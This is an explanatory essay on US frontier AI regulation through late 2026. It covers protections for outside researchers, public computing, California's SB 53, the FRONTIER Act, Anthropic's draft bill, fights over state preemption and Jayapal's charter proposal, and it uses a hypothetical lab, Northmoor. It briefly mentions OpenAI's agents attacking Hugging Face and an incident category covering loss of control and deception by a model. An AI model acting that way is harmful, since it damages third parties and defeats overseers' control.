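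More than 350 researchers and advocates signed the letter, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. The journalist Lucas Mearian reported that they included university professors and executives from Mozilla and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. ARVA, a group that studies flaws in AI systems, also supported the letter. Kapoor and Narayanan, who had argued against licensing, helped organise it. The Algorithmic Justice League had separately proposed legal protection for outside auditors, and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation, had proposed similar protection for people who study social media.

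An early draft of the letter led OpenAI to extend its legal protections to academic research on model safety. But these protections were voluntary, so a company could withdraw them, and they let outsiders test only what a customer can see. Stanford HAI later complained that companies still revealed little about their training data, and that neither the government nor independent researchers could check the results of companies' internal tests.

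This proposal attracted such varied people because it would cost a startup almost nothing and would not restrict open weights, so nearly every camp would prefer it to the status quo. Supporters of licensing could want it too, since a licensing authority would need good evidence about the models it judges.

### Public computing power

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) favours public spending on the resources that startups lack. In *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, the firm suggests a national institute that would give entrepreneurs, small businesses and researchers access to computing power, datasets and testing tools. Mozilla signed the July 2026 open-weights letter, which asked for more computing power for startups and researchers.

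Governments had begun to provide some public computing. In January 2024, the National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives American researchers access to computing, data and models. Companies including Nvidia and Microsoft donated some of the resources. In California, SB 53 set up a group to design a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but made the work depend on later funding.

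AI ethics researchers had reservations about the federal plan. In 2021, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society warned that a national resource could strengthen the largest technology companies if the government rented computing from them. A startup investor might not mind who owns the chips as long as they are cheap, but renting from those companies is a serious flaw for someone who wants to reduce their power.

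Public computing also does less to reduce concentration at the frontier than its supporters might hope. A public cluster of 1,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would need more than three years to train one model with 10^26 FLOP, even if nobody else used it, so it wouldn't create a rival to the big laboratories. The same cluster could help hundreds of research teams train small models or audit existing ones, which would make the big laboratories easier to scrutinise.

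Groups that agree to build a computing cluster can still disagree about who gets to use it. In *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), a16z told the federal government that it must put startups first. People who study biased hiring software might want the same computing time for work that no investor would fund.

New federal money was still uncertain at the end of 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that included AI research funding. They then split it into separate bills. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the House Science Committee had in July approved the bills it was responsible for, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

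### What California required

Startup investors campaigned hard against SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires less of developers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report about it before release and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Developers that also have revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

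The law also protects whistleblowers. If a safety researcher at the imaginary Northmoor thought the company was hiding its August test result, she could report the danger to the state attorney general, and Northmoor could not legally punish her for it. But nobody could use SB 53 to stop the company from publishing the weights in October.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Andreessen Horowitz rejects the general approach because it thinks states should punish harmful uses of AI within their borders and leave the rules on building models to Congress. The firm argues that developers need one set of rules because models cross state lines.

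Its own idea of disclosure, which it compares to a food label, is much more modest than California's. The developer of a powerful model would state who built it and when, the period its training data covers, its intended uses, the kinds of input and output it handles, its languages and its terms of service. Northmoor could truthfully provide all of this without mentioning pathogens. A startup investor and a safety campaigner who both say they support transparency may therefore want quite different documents.

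### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal for disclosure is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office (2026) describes three tiers of developer, each with all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | What it must do |
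|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Register, publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit, and report catastrophic risks from its models |
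| Very large | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Hire an independent verification organisation that can see its records at any time |

A catastrophic risk is a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model would have to contribute materially, for example by giving help that isn't otherwise publicly available with making a biological weapon. This is close to the marginal-risk test open-weights advocates had asked for. Verification organisations would instead assess whether the developer has reduced the risk enough for the model's benefits to outweigh it. That resembles the safety case Gary Marcus described to the Senate in 2023, except that nobody has to approve it before release.

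Northmoor would probably be in the lowest tier. Its training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP might cost about $140 million at the optimistic rental prices that Heim and Koessler used, far below $1 billion. Northmoor would have to describe the model's risks in its report, but it could publish the report on the same day as the weights and remove details that threatened public safety. The August result also doesn't fit the definition of a critical safety incident, which covers stolen weights, actual harm, loss of control and certain kinds of deception by the model. Officials might first hear of the problem when it was too late to act.

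A Commerce Department official could raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. If developers learn to reach the same capability with less computing, the bill would cover fewer dangerous models over time, and only Congress could change that.

The bill's thresholds are reassuring for startups. Representative Scott Franklin, another sponsor, said it would apply only to a "handful of companies" and not to startups, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That is nearly right, but the bill adds the computing used in any later "substantial modification" to that of the original training run, so a startup that heavily modified someone else's very large open model might become a frontier developer. Commerce would have 180 days to write the rule defining what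 counts.

### Who backed the bill

A few days after Lori Trahan introduced the bill, her office published *What They're Saying*, a release quoting praise from nine organisations. Most of them work on AI safety or on checking AI systems, and none clearly belongs to any of the four camps that opposed licensing. Her office chose whom to quote, so the release doesn't prove that the camps disliked the bill, but it suggests that the bill, the most detailed alternative to a licence, found its keenest supporters outside them.

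Many of the nine had reservations. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" but wanted some flaws fixed. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) worried that the bill would override state laws before their federal replacements were ready. If Commerce missed its 180-day deadline, developers might temporarily face neither set of rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) was also mixed.

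According to Saxena, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said that large AI developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits. That list leaves out startup investors and civil libertarians, who had been two of the loudest opponents of a licence.

The audits are the least settled part of the FRONTIER Act. A very large developer would hire its own verifier, which gives the verifier a reason not to upset a customer. The bill has two main safeguards. The Commerce Department would license the verifiers, which are the only organisations that would need a licence under the bill, and Congress's auditors would report each year on the verifiers' independence.

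At a conference on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, said lawmakers first had to define what an AI audit would measure (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He has a point, because there is no agreed standard for judging whether a model's benefits outweigh a small chance of a pandemic, whereas an accountant can compare a company's books with accounting standards.

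The July bill seems to have dropped whistleblower protection. The June draft included it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but none of the nine sections in the summary of the new bill covers it. The sponsors may have put it in one of their other bills. If not, an employee at Northmoor would have more protection under California's law than under the federal one.

### Who could stop a model

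The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and require written findings, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. A developer that defied an order could face penalties of up to $10 million a day for each violation.

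This would give developers most of what Anthropic lacked when Commerce forced it to turn off Fable 5 in June. It satisfies Mark and Scher's four safeguards fairly well, although the meaning of "imminent" will be unclear until a court interprets it. The bill would also bar every other federal official from restricting a frontier model on these grounds. An official could still give a different reason, such as access by foreigners, which Commerce cited for the June order.

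Anthropic has proposed a stricter limit on the government. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft that the company had shared privately with members of Congress by early November. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would require published safety plans, incident reports and regular reviews by outside evaluators, who would have to warn Commerce within 72 hours of finding an imminent risk. It would also protect whistleblowers. But Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and no other agency could suspend one at all.

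The two proposals also cover slightly different companies. Anthropic's June framework, on which the draft builds, would apply to developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts. The FRONTIER Act's large tier requires both revenue and spending. Anthropic's rules would therefore cover a laboratory that spent $2 billion a year and sold nothing, but the Act's large tier would not.

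Going to a judge first should appeal to civil libertarians who object to officials deciding what people may publish. It also suits Anthropic, which had just lost two models for more than two weeks because of a letter from Commerce. A few days in court may not matter much for a model that the company runs on its own machines, but they could matter a great deal for open weights. If Commerce learned of Northmoor's August result two days before the October release, it would have two days to convince a judge, and a ruling after the release would come too late to stop it.

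Either standard might be too demanding for Northmoor's case anyway. The staff know that the model helps someone modify a pathogen, but not that anyone is about to kill 50 people with it. Under licensing, an official could refuse the release because of the test result alone, while both of these proposals would require the official to show that a catastrophe was close.

### The fight over state laws

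Startup investors and civil-society groups disagreed most openly about whether federal law should override state AI laws. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state enforcement of most AI laws. The Senate removed the moratorium from a budget bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once he knew it would fail.

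Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute had argued against the moratorium before a House subcommittee that May. Andreessen Horowitz took the other side. In *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, the firm argues that differing state laws may burden large companies but have "the power to cripple Little Tech", its name for startups, some of which have no full-time lawyer.

This is the entrenchment argument again, applied to state laws instead of a licensing authority. If complying with each state's law cost $100,000, twenty different laws would cost a startup $2 million, an amount a large company could easily afford. The argument is strong against laws that cover ordinary AI products but weak against SB 53, whose heaviest duties don't apply to companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

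CCIA's economist estimated that overriding state AI laws with one national rule would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. CCIA's study also found that only 131 of the 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 became law.

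After the Senate vote, the Trump administration tried to bypass Congress. In December 2025, the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws were "onerous". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which had written the Zero Trust framework with AI Now and Accountable Tech, replied that a president has no authority to abolish state laws. It made the same objection when the Federal Trade Commission claimed in July 2026 that federal rules could displace laws like Colorado's, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

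The White House also lobbied state legislatures. In February 2026 it told the leader of Utah's senate that a frontier AI bill there was "unfixable". The bill, written by Republican Doug Fiefia, used a threshold of 10^26 operations and reserved its heaviest duties for companies with revenue of at least $500 million, as SB 53 did. It passed a state House committee without dissent but died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

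The Constitution limits state laws that burden business in other states, and judges have to weigh that burden against a law's benefits. In *The Evidence Gap*, an article for Andreessen Horowitz, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) argue that judges almost never have the data to do this properly. That is a reasonable argument for letting Congress decide, but legislators would need much of the same data.

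### From a ceiling to a floor

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft proposed that Congress regulate frontier developers and that states, in return, give up regulating the development of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the idea had already caused trouble for Trahan.

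Two software trade groups welcomed the bargain, but many others objected to it. Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the main American trade-union federation, criticised the override, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). In a letter, 203 lawmakers from 42 states also opposed the override. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

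Trahan told Hendrix that she would override state laws only in exchange for the strongest possible federal standard, because preemption without one is just a moratorium. She also thought the three-year limit would force Congress to return to the subject. Fiefia was unimpressed, saying in December that three years "is a lifetime in AI".

The June draft would have blocked state laws such as California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. DAIR's researchers had asked for that kind of disclosure in 2023. The narrower July bill would stop states from adding to developers' duties only on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting, so AB 2013 would probably survive. However, the July summary gives no end date for the override.

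With its new scope, the July bill would do little for startup advocates who wanted relief from the patchwork of state laws. It would mainly displace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, which few startups have to worry about. The laws that do affect startups, on hiring software or chatbots for children, would mostly stay.

On 19 November, after Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, Trahan released a summary of a new version. It would make the federal law a minimum standard instead of a maximum, so more protective state laws would survive. For example, if federal law gave a developer 72 hours to report an incident and a state gave it 24, the July text would block the state's rule, while the new version would allow it.

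It won't always be so easy to tell which law is stronger. If the state's 24-hour rule covered only incidents that hurt someone, while the federal rule also covered near misses, each would protect people in a way the other didn't. A judge would have to compare them, and developers would still face several sets of rules in the meantime. At the December conference, Schruers said the aim should be a consistent national approach. Alan Butler, EPIC's director, wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. He thought that if the federal law was strong enough, courts could deal with any direct conflicts in the usual way.

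Butler's position shows that EPIC doesn't object to national rules as such, and neither does Public Citizen. In July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Public Citizen's *Congressional Open Letter* (2026) complained that companies were testing frontier systems without legally enforceable standards. These groups want federal law to add to state law, while startup investors want it to replace some state law.

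The new version was only a proposal in early December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would also require disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Her office had not released the full text. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote in December, but a bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January has to start again.

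Democrats will then have at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, four short of the 60 they usually need to pass a bill. They would also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Neither Butler nor Fiefia expected a comprehensive law within a year, and Schruers doubted that any law that did pass would be comprehensive.

### A licence for every AI company

On 1 October 2026, Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, proposed a much broader licence than any Altman had suggested. Her office's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026) says every AI company would need a federal charter to do business in the United States, as a national bank does. Companies that broke their charter's terms or endangered the public would have to shut down.

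Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a plan under which Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more and a new authority would approve the rest. Charters would need renewal after ten years. Companies would have to prove in government laboratories that high-risk systems are safe before releasing them. Every company would need a union representative and a public-interest advocate on its board, and its executives would certify its compliance quarterly under penalty of perjury. States could pass stricter rules.

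In 2023, critics said that requiring a licence would help a few companies dominate AI. Jayapal shares that fear but proposes a licence to prevent it. Her charter would forbid a company from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, so Amazon, which sells cloud computing and develops its own models, would have to give up one or the other. A chartered company also couldn't run a search engine or a social network. The critics had assumed that the largest companies would find a licence easiest to get, but several of those companies would have to break themselves up to qualify for Jayapal's.

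Small companies would still find a charter hard to comply with. A five-person startup would need an independent safety officer, outside board members and quarterly certificates, and it would have fewer people to share the work than Amazon has. Approval by Congress also carries a risk of corruption. American states once chartered banks one at a time by votes of the legislature, and banks bribed legislators. A company worth $1 billion would have good reason to court the members who voted on its renewal.

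Depending on its final wording, the charter might rule out releasing high-risk models as open weights. Companies would have to keep an emergency shutdown system that federal inspectors could trigger by direct order, and no such system can shut down downloaded copies.

Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed the framework. She said banks, drug makers and nuclear operators have long had to meet public terms, "and AI companies should be no different". Common Dreams reported that Haworth also praised it. She had opposed the June draft because it would override state laws, which the charter wouldn't do. Her group had also praised Biden's reporting rule in 2023, so she was consistent in wanting more government oversight.

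According to News India Times, Amba Kak testified at a hearing on surveillance and AI that Jayapal held in September, shortly before Jayapal released the framework. Kak's testimony doesn't amount to an endorsement of that framework. AI Now helped write the Zero Trust framework, which would also make companies prove their systems safe before release. But Zero Trust warns against complicated rules that overburden small businesses, and someone who took that warning seriously could easily object to the charter.

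Jayapal had not turned the framework into a bill by late November. The framework doesn't define "AI company", so a shop that adds a chatbot to its website can't yet tell whether it would need a charter.
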